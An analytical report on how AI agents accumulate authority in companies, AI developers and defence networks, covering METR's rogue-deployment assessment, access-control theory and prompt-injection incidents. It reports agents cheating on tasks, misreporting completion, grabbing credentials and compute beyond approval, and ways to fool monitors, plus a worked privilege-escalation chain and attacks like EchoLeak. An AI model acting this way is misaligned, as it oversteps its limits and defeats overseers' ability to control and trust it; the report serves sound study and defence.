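Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions that customers' agents took through its API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on the most complex. Claude made all these classifications, often without being able to tell a real action from a simulated one, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering.

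Permissions matter most for a takeover, but there seems to be no comparable data series that tracks them. Product changes do show agents gaining authority. Within about a year, AWS's agent went from reading systems to making approved changes, and Microsoft's incident plans went from asking before acting to acting first. It is much less clear how many customers use these settings, and on which systems.

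### Forecasts

The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that AI agents would make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024, and that a third of business applications would include agents by then. Two months later it predicted that 40 percent of business applications would include agents built for particular tasks by the end of 2026. The second forecast gives a higher share two years sooner. Gartner had changed either its definition or its view, and either change is a reason to doubt the exact numbers.

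The definitions these forecasts use also limit what they can show about authority. An application "includes" an agent whether that agent drafts replies or deletes servers, and a "day-to-day decision" could be the choice of a meeting time. In work sponsored by Microsoft, IDC, another research firm, forecast 1.3 billion agents by 2028, but that count depends heavily on whether a program that runs for a minute is an agent.

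Most of these predictions haven't come due yet, but an older one can be checked. In 2024 Gartner predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after the trial stage by the end of 2025. S&P Global's 2025 survey found that the average organisation had scrapped 46 percent of its AI trials before production. The measures differ, but Gartner's prediction was about right or even too optimistic. Gartner now forecasts both rapid adoption of agents and the cancellation of more than 40 percent of agent projects by the end of 2027. Both can happen, and a cancelled project may leave working credentials behind.

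### Why companies delegate, and what holds them back

Waiting for people slows work down. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that many users think constant human review defeats the purpose of automation. Anthropic says customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, though this may be because keener users adopted it first. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports that agents now help smaller operations teams find the causes of failures and install fixes faster.

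Demand for software fixes is growing because AI is finding so many flaws, including the thousands that Anthropic's Glasswing partners found. A flaw stays dangerous on each affected machine until the owner installs the fix, and attackers can study a published fix to work out what flaw it corrects. An agent that installs fixes quickly needs permission to change and restart production systems on a large scale. Defenders therefore have a good reason to give agents the kind of access that would be most useful to a misaligned AI.

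Unreliability is the main thing slowing the growth of agents' authority. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said at the company's December 2026 conference that customers often cite lack of trust as the reason they keep agents out of production. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports his example of an agent that makes an error in 0.1 percent of its steps. Garman said this agent would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 35 percent of the time (0.999^1000 is nearer 37 percent). To reach 99 percent, it would have to cut its errors to about one step in 100,000. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the whole task fail. Agents often notice a failed step and try again, so most will do better than this, but retrying can't undo some errors, such as deleting a database.

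Garman was introducing AWS Greenlight, a service now in preview. A company describes its rules in ordinary language, and Greenlight translates them into mathematical logic and checks the agent's actions against them. It can also draft rules from company documents and infer some from agents' past actions. This kind of check is much stronger than a written instruction like the one the agent at PocketOS ignored.

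Garman's claim that there is "no chance of misinterpretation" goes too far, because the proof covers the rule as translated, and the translation can be wrong. Rules inferred from agents' past behaviour could also authorise habits that nobody had questioned, and an agent can do harm through actions that the rules allow. AWS is offering Greenlight as a replacement for constant human approval, so a better safety control may lead companies to give their agents more authority.

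AWS makes customers responsible for limiting the agent's roles and for the trustworthiness of the data it reads, and Amazon's reply about Kiro similarly blamed the access settings. Customers therefore have more reason to be careful than the vendor that chooses the default settings. Insurers have also started to protect themselves. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company that can't insure an agent's mistakes may keep a person in charge of the costly decisions.

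Regulation slows the growth of agents' authority more in industry than in ordinary cloud computing. The international guidance notes that operators may have to produce an audit trail of AI decisions, which is hard when nobody can explain them. The EU's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply as high-risk, and it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. An agent that restarts a retailer's servers faces no comparable rules.

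### Whether reliability comes first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the checks on AI agents' authority will mostly hold. They think the risk depends on how much power people give an AI, and that people give it slowly. A system has to perform reliably where less is at stake long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it rather than trust it with anything more important.

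Some of the 2026 evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. AWS first barred its agent from changing anything, then allowed changes one at a time. Microsoft advises customers to watch its agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then automate only the kinds they always approve. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which is the order of events Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Anthropic also concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. In industrial control, where mistakes can kill people, language models remain mostly on the business side.

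Narayanan and Kapoor describe how careful organisations extend trust. Their argument fits less well where nobody deliberately decides to delegate, and a good deal of access comes from carelessness. PocketOS never judged its coding agent reliable enough to control production, but the agent found a key that let it do so. Amazon says the access in the Kiro case came from a misconfigured role. A customer who sets up an incident plan on Azure and keeps the default setting gives the agent authority on its first day, before the weeks of observation that Microsoft recommends.

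Even a deliberate decision to give an agent more authority can rest on weak evidence. Microsoft's test for switching to Autonomous is whether people keep approving the same kind of action. But Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt, and Anthropic's testers let most of the dangerous ones through. A long record of approvals may show that the agent is reliable, or that its supervisor stopped reading the proposals. A company could check by adding a few bad proposals to the queue and counting how many its staff reject.

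A trial period is also better at revealing mistakes than intentions. A clumsy agent will probably make noticeable errors within a month, but a misaligned agent that understood it was on trial could propose sensible repairs until the company switched it to Autonomous. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this possibility and treat deception as an engineering problem to work on during development and after deployment. They may be right, but their approach relies on researchers to detect deception that the trial would miss.

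## Agents inside AI developers and on government networks

Much of the research on detecting deception takes place at the companies that build AI models, and agents now help with it. These companies also hold the weights of their models, the systems that train new ones, and enough hardware to run a great many copies. Agents elsewhere mostly can't reach these assets. For example, an agent with an ordinary company's cloud account can rent machines but has no strong model to run on them. Governments hold classified data and command armed forces, and no coding, security or cloud agent can do either through its own permissions.

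Developers also tend to have the strongest agents first. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that built them, and that some would never be released. AI researchers are scarce and valuable, so a company that automates their work can get ahead of its rivals, and it may not want to sell them the model that does it.

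Anthropic's August 2026 risk report supports the prediction. According to the newsletter post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company has a model somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 that it will use only internally. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's staff use this model heavily.

### What METR found at four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies chose which of their non-public details METR could publish, but they had no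 right to approve the public report.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It judged the agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents could finish software projects that take a human expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. For example, they could recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing its source code. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

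80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary from a careers nonprofit, describes a test in which a METR researcher wrote 32 strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones. Agents also disguised suspicious commands in ways that made the commands stand out more.

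An agent working inside an AI developer is already past the outer defences, so it doesn't need the hacking skill to breach them. But its access doesn't make it better at staying hidden, which METR found the agents did badly.

The evidence on motive came mostly from hard tasks, where agents routinely deceived users or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to finish it. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts at one programming task after METR made the task hard enough. In another case, the same model was instructed to use GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and had the password to an account for it, but the account had run out of credit. The agent reasoned that the scorer checked only the output, so it found a free AI model on the internet and used that instead.

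The stakes there were trivial, but the agent did acquire computing power without approval. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent trying to finish a task has a reason to take over spare machines, but much less reason to keep them afterwards.

What an agent could do depended heavily on the permissions of the employee it worked for. 80,000 Hours explains that an agent can usually use that employee's normal tools, including those that start jobs on the company's cloud. Some of those jobs ran outside the system that monitored AI agents. An agent could therefore get roughly as much computing power as its user could, without anyone casually noticing. At Anthropic, this might have been enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model.

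Model weights had better protection, at least at some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to them, so an agent using one employee's account would have had to persuade a second person. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such rule at Meta.

David Rein, who wrote the 32 strategies, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude. Rein disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, and Anthropic fixed weaknesses as Rein found them. But nobody was monitoring Rein's notes, and METR thinks monitors that also covered them would have caught Rein almost immediately. The most advanced models have to work through hard problems in written reasoning, which monitors can read, so it would be much harder for a model to do what Rein did. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a deeply misaligned Claude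 within days, or weeks at most, and could reverse most of the damage.

That estimate depends on models continuing to write down what they are really planning. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained models to make their reasoning look good. However, according to thezvi's summary, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that training had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to leave out whatever lowers the grade.

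METR concluded that agents at all four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. To stay hidden during an investigation, an agent would have to make cloud logs, billing records, transcripts and credentials consistent with one another.

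### How far to trust the result, and for how long

METR discloses the concessions it made to get this access. Any company could leave the pilot without METR announcing it, so a reader can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information, and METR flagged a removal only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It says its need for good relationships with the companies influenced some of these choices.

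Terms like these tend to keep bad news out of a report, so the finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is hard to dismiss. The reassuring half of the findings deserves more caution, although METR states that it disclosed any omission that was important to its conclusions, and the agents' clumsiness appeared in METR's own tests.

A bigger problem is that the models METR assessed are now about nine months old. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. OpenAI's test agents have since broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to trace the intrusion to them. AISI's tests showed that newer models are also far better at hacking. But nobody was defending AISI's network, so they provide little evidence about whether agents have become better at hiding.

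### What developers disclose about their own agents

OpenAI's internal coding agents can reach selected company systems and read the documentation and code behind its safeguards, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). An agent could therefore study some of the controls meant to contain it. After each session ends, another model reviews the agent's actions and reasoning and refers suspicious cases to human reviewers. This could catch an agent that had planted a backdoor for later use, but it would come too late to stop one from copying data out of the company during the session.

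OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on problems for long periods. During limited use by OpenAI staff, the model failed in ways the company's tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access. The company restored limited access after building new tests, monitoring whole runs instead of single steps, and giving users more control.

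Anthropic's disclosures are more specific about credentials. In February, the Indian broadcaster NDTV quoted the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as describing "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during an internal pilot. These tokens are credentials, so the model was using its existing access to get more. The report attributed this sort of behaviour to the model's eagerness to finish tasks.

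In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic assessed the risk that a model with powerful tools and access inside an organisation could tamper with its systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February. By August it had raised the rating to "low", which SiliconANGLE reports the company attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. According to thezvi, Anthropic also disclosed in the August report a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted.

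"Low" has no agreed meaning, and Anthropic is judging its own systems. The admission about unmonitored agents is more informative, because a company has little to gain from making it.

These companies mostly use their own models as monitors, so a misaligned model might deliberately fail to report its own misbehaviour. 80,000 Hours describes a test for this, in which the company slips invented examples of misbehaviour into the material the monitor reads and counts how many the monitor reports. Companies weren't doing this on a large scale in May because most of them didn't yet think such collusion was a problem. The test could fail if the monitor can tell invented cases from real ones.

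### AI on defence networks

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, grades its computing environments by Impact Level. Level 5 holds its most sensitive unclassified data, level 6 holds information classified up to secret, and level 7 holds more highly classified material. The department's spring 2026 release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to deploy AI on levels 6 and 7. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department would use these tools.

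Most military personnel encounter AI through GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 for unclassified work. By September 2026 it had 1.7 million users, up from an earlier count of more than 1.3 million, and about half a million of them were heavy users, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at a conference that month that the department would also extend frontier models to the secret and top secret networks and to special access programmes, which have even tighter restrictions.

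Staff can build their own agents on the platform with a version of Google's Gemini, and those agents are formally authorised to operate at level 5. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports that staff built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks. By mid-April, staff had used the agents in 1.1 million sessions, about 11 per agent, so many were probably experiments tried only a few times.

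These figures measure how many people use AI, and the networks determine what data it can read, but neither shows what an agent is allowed to do. According to Breaking Defense, the most popular agents draft routine documents, such as reports on the lessons of an exercise, and a person is supposed to review each draft. An agent like this may read a lot of sensitive material without being able to change a setting on any military system.

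In September, a US official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that GenAI.mil was much less useful than the commercial tools available at home. The official said the platform offered no programming interface, couldn't work inside an email inbox and didn't allow the official to build agents. The last complaint is hard to reconcile with the figure of 103,000 agents. The official may have meant agents that operate other software, or may not have had access to the agent-building tool.

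### Authority to act

Army Cyber Command has given agents more authority than GenAI.mil appears to. In April 2026 it set up a small task force to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and the task force has since planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents train in a sandbox before working inside the Army's part of the defence network. People check their work and retrain them before they move on to another task.

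The head of the command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said the Army treats each agent "just like a human operator" with basic permissions and plans to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". He said none of the agents had strayed, which offers some reassurance, but their jobs have been narrow so far and the command is planning for agents with wider powers. The Army has also narrowed more than 100 industry proposals to two for a separate set of agents that will defend its networks.

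AI agents have much more limited control over force. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that offers target options to a commander. According to news reports, the military also uses AI to identify and rank targets during live operations. An AI that ranks targets can influence whom the military attacks, especially if commanders have only seconds to consider its list, but a person must still give the order.

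A newer Pentagon project could have AI making decisions as well as reading data. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the department will use AI in its classification process. A document's classification determines who may read it, so if officials accept the AI's markings without checking them, the AI will in effect be granting and refusing access to other people.

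### Insider rules written for people

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that the US government should treat AI models in sensitive settings as potential insiders. The government's definition of an insider threat covers harm done with authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly", so an AI agent that carelessly leaked a secret file would meet it even without malicious goals.

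Most insider-threat rules apply to people. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* names two that refer to "a person", a section of the 2017 defence authorisation act and the Pentagon's instruction on insider threats. The manual for defence contractors defines insiders as "personnel". A department that follows these rules vets its staff before giving them access to secrets, keeps vetting them afterwards, and monitors what they do on classified networks. Those definitions don't clearly require it to do the same for an AI model.

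Pistillo and colleagues recommend that departments test models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously and block misaligned actions promptly, and add controls that would prevent harm even if testing and monitoring failed. They also want the government to define in advance what behaviour would cause a model to lose its access.

Their evidence that models might misuse access comes mostly from experiments, and they acknowledge that models may behave differently in real use. They still overstate the case by calling the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. A department can test a copy of a model thousands of times before trusting it and can read its reasoning, neither of which is possible with an employee. On the other hand, the threat of prison doesn't deter a model, and every copy may share the same fault. Rules for AI should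 therefore borrow from the rules for people but be adapted to these differences.

The gap may also be narrower than it sounds, because AI is subject to the same computer security rules as other software. Pentagon officials relied on those rules when they described their safeguards to Breaking Defense in April, two months before the memorandum. One said the level 5 authorisation showed that the agents met "rigorous security controls" for handling information. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, said a team was working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of workflows that use AI.

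Only Malpass's reply addresses the memorandum's concern. A security authorisation can show that a system protects its data from outsiders, but not that an insider won't misuse data it is allowed to see. Andrew Mapes, another senior official in the same office, argued for moving quickly anyway because the military would fall behind its adversaries if it spent five or ten years introducing each new technology.

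### What each setting could contribute to a takeover

An AI developer is the one place where an agent can find both model weights and the hardware to run them. An agent that can call a model the company is already running may not need to copy the weights to start a small rogue deployment. To survive outside the company, it would need a copy, and the rule requiring two people's approval is a real barrier to getting one. Running many copies in secret would also be difficult, because other teams want the same hardware and the company keeps records of who uses it.

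An agent might do better to misuse its assigned work, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, than to use hardware secretly. An agent that helps train the next model could try to pass on its own goals, and that model would keep running after the company cancelled the agent's credentials. An agent that helps with safety research could falsify the results people use to decide whether a model is trustworthy. The approved work would also supply computing power. METR found no agent doing this, and its evidence that agents had poor strategic judgement suggests that those of early 2026 would have done it badly.

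Access to government networks would mainly help an AI gain influence over people. Classified files could help it blackmail officials or deceive them convincingly, and if a military relies on its advice, it has some influence over the use of force. The Army's agents could also help mislead or disable defenders if their permissions grow as planned. The network they work on is itself an essential system.

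Recent experience suggests that removing a model from these networks takes time. The Pentagon decided to drop Anthropic after the company insisted on contract terms restricting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic was on the Pentagon's blacklist by mid-April, but about a tenth of the classified work still ran on its models on 10 September, according to an estimate that under secretary Emil Michael gave reporters. This was an orderly migration to other suppliers, and the Pentagon could presumably have cut the models off much faster in an emergency by accepting the disruption. Earlier, when it relied on Anthropic's models alone, it would have had nothing to replace them with.

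## How privilege passes through chains of agents and tools

The Army's agents will work alongside other programs that have their own permissions, as agents in companies already do. An agent that lacks a permission may be able to get a program that has it to act on the agent's behalf. A list of each agent's permissions can therefore understate what the agent is able to do.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

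The classic example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

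The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user typed the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. Blocking the compiler from writing to other directories wouldn't work, because users had good reasons to request such writes. A list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a sensitive file. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and couldn't specify which one it was using.

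Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use that file. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records couldn't provide a capability for those records.

An AI agent with a privileged token is in much the same position as the compiler. The token corresponds to the compiler's licence, the text the agent reads to the file name the user typed, and a customer database could replace the billing file. The database checks the token, as the operating system checked the licence, but neither check shows whose wishes the program is carrying out.

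An agent is harder to protect than the compiler, though. The file name was an outsider's only way to influence where the compiler wrote, whereas an agent may treat any sentence it reads as an instruction. At Tymshare the harmful file name came from the user, but an agent can get a harmful instruction from a stranger's email even when its user's request is honest. The instruction can also come from another agent. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) classifies attacks through messages between agents as confused deputy attacks.

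### Drawing the paths

Transitive privilege is what an identity can reach indirectly, through other agents, tools or credentials it can use. It can be found with a graph that has a point for every identity and resource in a company. An arrow goes from A to B if A can act as B, read B's secrets (such as its key), or change the code B runs. If a path of arrows leads from A to B, A can do whatever B can do.

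Let P(x) be the permissions that x holds directly. The full reach of x, R(x), is the union of P(x) and P(y) for every y reachable by a path from x. The transitive privilege of x is the set of permissions in R(x) but not in P(x).

Suppose a software company runs four agents.

| Agent | Its job | Arrow to another identity |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Reads customers' complaints and turns bug reports into tests | Can change the code run by the testing agent |
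| Testing agent | Runs the tests on a build machine | Can read the secret of the release agent, which someone left in a settings file there |
| Release agent | Packages new versions and asks for deployment | Can act as the deployment account |
| Reporting agent | Reads usage statistics | None |

None of the four agents has permission to change the production database. Only the deployment account, an ordinary service account, does. But the support agent can write a test that copies the release agent's key out of the settings file. Once the testing agent runs the test, the support agent can use the key to pose as the release agent, obtain the deployment account's token and change the database. It doesn't exploit a software flaw at any step.

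A manager who reviewed the agents one at a time would probably consider the support agent harmless. Removing any arrow on its path would stop it from reaching production, and the easiest to remove is the one that depends on the forgotten key. The release agent could still reach production, because its job requires it.

A computer can quickly find everything that a given identity can reach in a fixed graph, because the search time is proportional to the number of points and arrows. Drawing the graph correctly is harder, because people leave out arrows for keys they have forgotten. A company with 1,000 identities has 999,000 possible arrows between them. The graph also changes when an agent issues a key, writes a tool or starts another agent, so the company needs to know whether any series of permitted changes could open a path later.

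### Whether a company can check in advance

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no general method can determine whether a given access right can spread within a computer system. They represent the system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might act on, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands can change the table, and each command checks that certain rights are present before it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. The table is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that didn't already contain it.

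The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any computation. Each program in the table represents one square of the machine's memory tape, and the program's rights over itself record the symbol on that square. Commands that move rights imitate the machine's steps, and a particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every system whether a right will leak.

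The proof relies on commands that create new rows, which let the tape grow without limit. Without creation the question has an answer, but finding it probably takes exponential time. Harrison and colleagues also found a method for systems in which each command makes a single change, so that no command can create something and grant rights over it in one step. (An error in their analysis of how hard this case is went unnoticed until Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected it.)

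An agent that starts a sub-agent and gives it a key combines creation with granting, and an agent that writes its own tools in effect adds new commands. If a platform lets agents do this freely, nobody can build a checker that correctly judges the safety of every arrangement they might produce. A company may still be able to prove that its own arrangement is safe. Harrison and colleagues advise engineers to work on restricted cases.

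The take-grant model is one of those restricted cases. In Snyder's (1980) *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, a program with a "take" right over another can copy that program's rights for itself, and a program with a "grant" right over another can give it copies of its own rights. Programs can also create new objects and remove rights. *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) showed that a computer can decide questions of this kind in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though programs can keep creating objects.

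If every point in the graph is an active program, a program can obtain a right if another program already has it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects the two. The arrows can point either way because the programs can cooperate. Suppose A can take B's rights, B has no rights over A, and only A can change the production database. B creates a new object that it can take from and grant to. A takes B's rights over that object and uses them to grant the object its database right, which B then takes from the object. OpenAI's test agents did something similar when they posted credentials to a shared message board.

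A platform that limited delegation to a few fixed rules could run this check whenever someone proposed a new connection. The check assumes full cooperation, so it would treat every agent in a connected group as holding everything that any of them holds. This is too pessimistic if some agents would refuse to cooperate, so Snyder also calculates the smallest number of programs that must take part. For a company, that is the number of agents that would have to be misaligned or deceived by an attacker. In the four-agent example it is one, because the testing agent runs whatever tests it finds.

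*Extending The Take-Grant Protection System* (Frank and Bishop, 1996) assigns a difficulty to each step in a chain of access, so defenders can find the easiest route and watch it first. The method suits AI agents because some steps need only a key, while others depend on persuading another agent.

### Attacks that used text

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An attacker could email an employee a message containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, Copilot could retrieve the message along with internal files, follow the instructions, and put private information into a web address that sent it to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no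 customers.

In November 2025, the security company AppOmni demonstrated an attack that passed from one agent to another in ServiceNow's software for handling workplace requests. By default, the agents could find each other and hand over tasks. A user with few rights could leave instructions in a record, and when someone else asked an agent to process that record, the agent could recruit a more powerful agent to copy or change data. The agents acted with the rights of the person who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the instructions. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation.

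Researchers found both of those problems before any known attacker used them, but an attacker did exploit a weakness in Cline, a coding tool with millions of users. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes how an agent that sorted problem reports shared build-system credentials with the process that released new versions. The attacker used prompt injection against the agent, which led to an unauthorised release. Although the agent's only job was sorting reports, the shared credentials gave it a route to everyone who installed the tool.

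In a small experiment by Goel, an agent followed instructions planted in a repository's files in nine of ten runs, and filtering the text reduced that only to five. In another test, a build script sent secrets to an outside address in all ten runs, and adding a check on what scripts could do prevented this every time. Blocking a forbidden action is much easier than recognising a hostile sentence among legitimate ones.

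Researchers have paid less attention to attacks that spread between agents over time. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers by the part of the system they cover and how quickly the threat acts. Some papers are counted more than once, giving 144 entries, of which only 9 concern slow-acting threats involving several agents, outside suppliers or governance.

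### Defences and their cost

The most direct answer to Hardy's problem is to have the agent use the requester's rights instead of its own. A company can do this with an on-behalf-of token, which limits the agent to what the requester may do. Goel notes that these tokens need extra infrastructure and can complicate work when the requester's rights are narrow.

Limiting an agent to the requester's rights protects a company from a dishonest requester, but not from a stranger whose text gets into an honest requester's task. In EchoLeak, Copilot used the rights of the employee who had asked the question. ServiceNow's agents also used the requester's rights, which made the attack most dangerous when the requester was an administrator.

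For longer chains, *CAPMAS* (2026) recommends that an action use only the rights that every participant in the chain holds. If the support agent asked the release agent to deploy something, the request would fail because the support agent has no right to deploy, but a developer with that right could still make the same request. The usual standard for exchanging tokens can record who passed a task to whom, but *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that it doesn't reduce the rights at each step. Narrowing the rights also doesn't settle how much access the original request needed, and *CAPMAS* notes that this can't be determined by the tokens from a sentence in ordinary language.

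Narrowing wouldn't close the path in the four-agent example, because the support agent presents the release agent's key instead of asking the release agent to act. The system then treats the request as a new one from the release agent. A company also has to tie keys to the programs that own them and control who can change the code those programs run.

Muruaga built a system that narrows rights at each step, compares actions with the declared task and forbids dangerous combinations of actions. For example, an agent that has read confidential files can't then send a message outside the company in the same session. Muruaga tested the system in 609 cases by inserting the attacker's action directly into the agent's work, so the test didn't rely on the model behaving well. The system reduced the success rate of attempts to send data out from between 75 and 100 percent, depending on the setting,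 to zero. It also reduced successful destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 percent, and successful manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, from 90.5 to 12.1 percent.

In ordinary use, agents' task completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused those actions. The protection also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9 percent.

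CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL uses two models. One plans the task from the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. The other extracts information from untrusted material but has no tools. Separate software runs the program and labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it. An instruction hidden in an email can change a piece of information, such as an address, but can't add a step to the plan.

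Protecting each agent this way doesn't always protect the chain. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a chain of three agents that all used CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The instruction never reached the planners of the coordinating and database agents, but the coordinating agent included it in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request and sent the email.

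The proposed remedy keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate channels when one agent calls another. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and 0.0 percent with the separate channels. Individual protection therefore stopped nearly all the attacks on that benchmark, but the job-applicant example shows what an attacker could do by targeting the remaining gap. The separate channels reduced the number of tasks agents completed, but only modestly for the strongest models.

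Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without CaMeL's optional rules about where data may go. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that turning on the rules halved CaMeL's performance on a set of banking tasks. They also found ways for information to leak despite the rules. CaMeL automatically retries a program after the rules block it. Whether the rules blocked it can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can force enough retries can recover the whole secret. Their own system, which has computer-checked security proofs, performed about as well as CaMeL without the rules and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

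### When nobody has deceived the agent

An outsider who wants to deceive an agent has to get text in front of it, often without knowing which other agents that agent can reach. The text must also survive each time one agent summarises it for the next, and investigators may later find and remove it. A misaligned agent can use the same chain of agents without any hostile text. It may know the company's systems well from its normal work, and it can wait until it comes across a useful access key.

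Some defences therefore work against only one of these threats. CaMeL trusts the model that writes the plan, so if that model is misaligned, the software will carry out a harmful plan, though its rules about where data may go could block parts of it. Removing paths from the graph and narrowing rights work whatever the agent's reasons. Muruaga's test is good evidence for this because it supplied the harmful action directly and didn't depend on the model being fooled. But the system checks each session separately, so an agent with somewhere to store confidential files could read them in one session and send them out in another.

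A misaligned agent might also have to deceive other agents in the chain. If the agent that runs the tests is aligned, a misaligned support agent could plant instructions for it as an outsider would, and separating instructions from data would help. This separation protects less if the agents are willing to cooperate, as the take-grant test assumes.

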